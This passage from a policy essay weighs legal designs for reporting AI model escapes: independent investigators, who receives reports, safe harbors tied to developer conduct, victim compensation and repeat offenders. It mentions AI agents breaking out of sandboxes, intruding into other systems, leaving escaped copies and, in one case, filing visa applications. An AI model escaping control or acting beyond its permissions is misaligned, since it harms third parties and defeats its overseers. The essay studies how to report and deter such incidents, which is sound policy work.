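Independent investigators would make it harder for a developer to describe a reckless decision as an accident. LawAI proposes letting California compel records and testimony, hire outside experts and publish the findings. Developers may reasonably worry about trade secrets, so Kolt and colleagues would share details of how a company builds its models only with the government, and share information about risks and repairs more widely. Finding independent investigators could be harder, given the ties Ramakrishnan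 describes between outside specialists and the leading developers. Congress had not decided who should conduct such investigations or how long they should take, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### Who receives the report

A regulator that receives reports directly can demand repairs and notice when a company reports its fifth similar incident. But developers will be less willing to report to an agency that can fine them. A separate body, like the one NASA provides for aviation reports, would seem less threatening, though it would have to persuade cloud providers and other agencies to act.

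Kolt and colleagues would look for recipients of reports that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learn and remain independent. Independence may be difficult within the US government, which buys from some developers and is in dispute with at least one. The official designing the White House task force's reporting process works for the Pentagon, which formally removed Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026 after a contract dispute. Anthropic is still fighting that decision in court, as LawAI recounts. A developer in that position could worry about how the Pentagon would use a report of its failures. Anthropic nevertheless told the government in October about the visa applications its model had filed.

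A promise from one agency also does not bind another. The Institute for Law & AI wants prosecutors to test whether the federal hacking law already covers developers whose agents break into other systems, and wants Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly cause such intrusions. If Congress did so, a company that reported an escape could be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. A statute could bar prosecutors from using the report but still let them bring a case with evidence from elsewhere. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a proposed Defense Department program with protected disclosures, but says other details remain vague.

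Other developers need to know what went wrong in an escape, but not which company it happened to. LawAI would let California send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members use shared information only for listed safety purposes, and a safe harbor could impose a similar limit. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute some. This would discourage free riding, but it would also keep warnings from the developers that take reporting least seriously, whose models may be the most likely to escape.

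### Who should lose protection

A safe harbor that excludes incidents causing serious harm is simple to explain and spares officials from forgiving a company after a disaster. But it removes the reason to report when a warning is most valuable. A better test would be based on the developer's conduct. A company that took reasonable care and reported within a day would keep its protection even if the escape caused a hospital a large loss. It would lose some of that protection if its managers ran a test in a sandbox they knew was broken.

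Even reckless developers need some reason to report an escape. If managers who ignored the gap get nothing for reporting, they have the strongest motive to hide the escape, and their copies are no less dangerous than anyone else's. The law could deny them help from the fund and keep punitive damages available, but exempt them from the surcharge if they reported promptly. Reporting would cost them at least $70 million without the fund's help, so they would come forward only if the surcharge were large or detection were likely. Lawmakers would have to choose between giving these managers a small reward and learning about fewer of the worst escapes.

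### Victims, care and empty reports

Critics can fairly object that victims should not pay for a developer's candor. If the developer stays silent and does nothing, the harm reaches $300 million and victims recover an average of $30 million, which leaves $270 million unpaid. If the law simply halved damages after a report, $25 million would go unpaid. Victims as a group would be much better off, but a hospital that could have traced the attack by itself would lose half its claim so that other hospitals could avoid an attack. With the fund, that hospital recovers its full loss.

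Whether a safe harbor makes developers less careful depends on whether they would have reported an escape without it. A developer that would have cleaned up quietly now expects an escape to cost it $15 million. The half-fund and the $100 million surcharge would raise that to $25 million, giving it more reason to prevent escapes. For a developer that would have reported anyway, the cost would fall from $70 million to $25 million, so critics are right that it would have less reason to take care. A levy that rose after each preventable escape would restore some of that lost incentive.

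Reports may also become a formality, as many disclosures to the Environmental Protection Agency did. LawAI notes that California's law does not authorize the state to demand a follow-up to a developer's brief first report. To discourage empty reports, a safe harbor could protect only the events and failures that a developer described, so a company that reported one escaped copy and left out twenty would get no protection for the twenty. Penalties for false reports would also help, but officials could enforce them only if they could check reports against the logs.

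Repeat offenders pose the hardest problem. If a developer can report an escape every few months and receive the same discount each time, it may find reporting cheaper than fixing its sandbox. If it loses all protection after one report, it has a reason to hide the next escape. The law could instead protect a developer after a second escape only if it had made the repairs it promised after the first. GovAI would have regulators follow up on such repairs, so they would know whether the model had escaped through the same gap or a new one.
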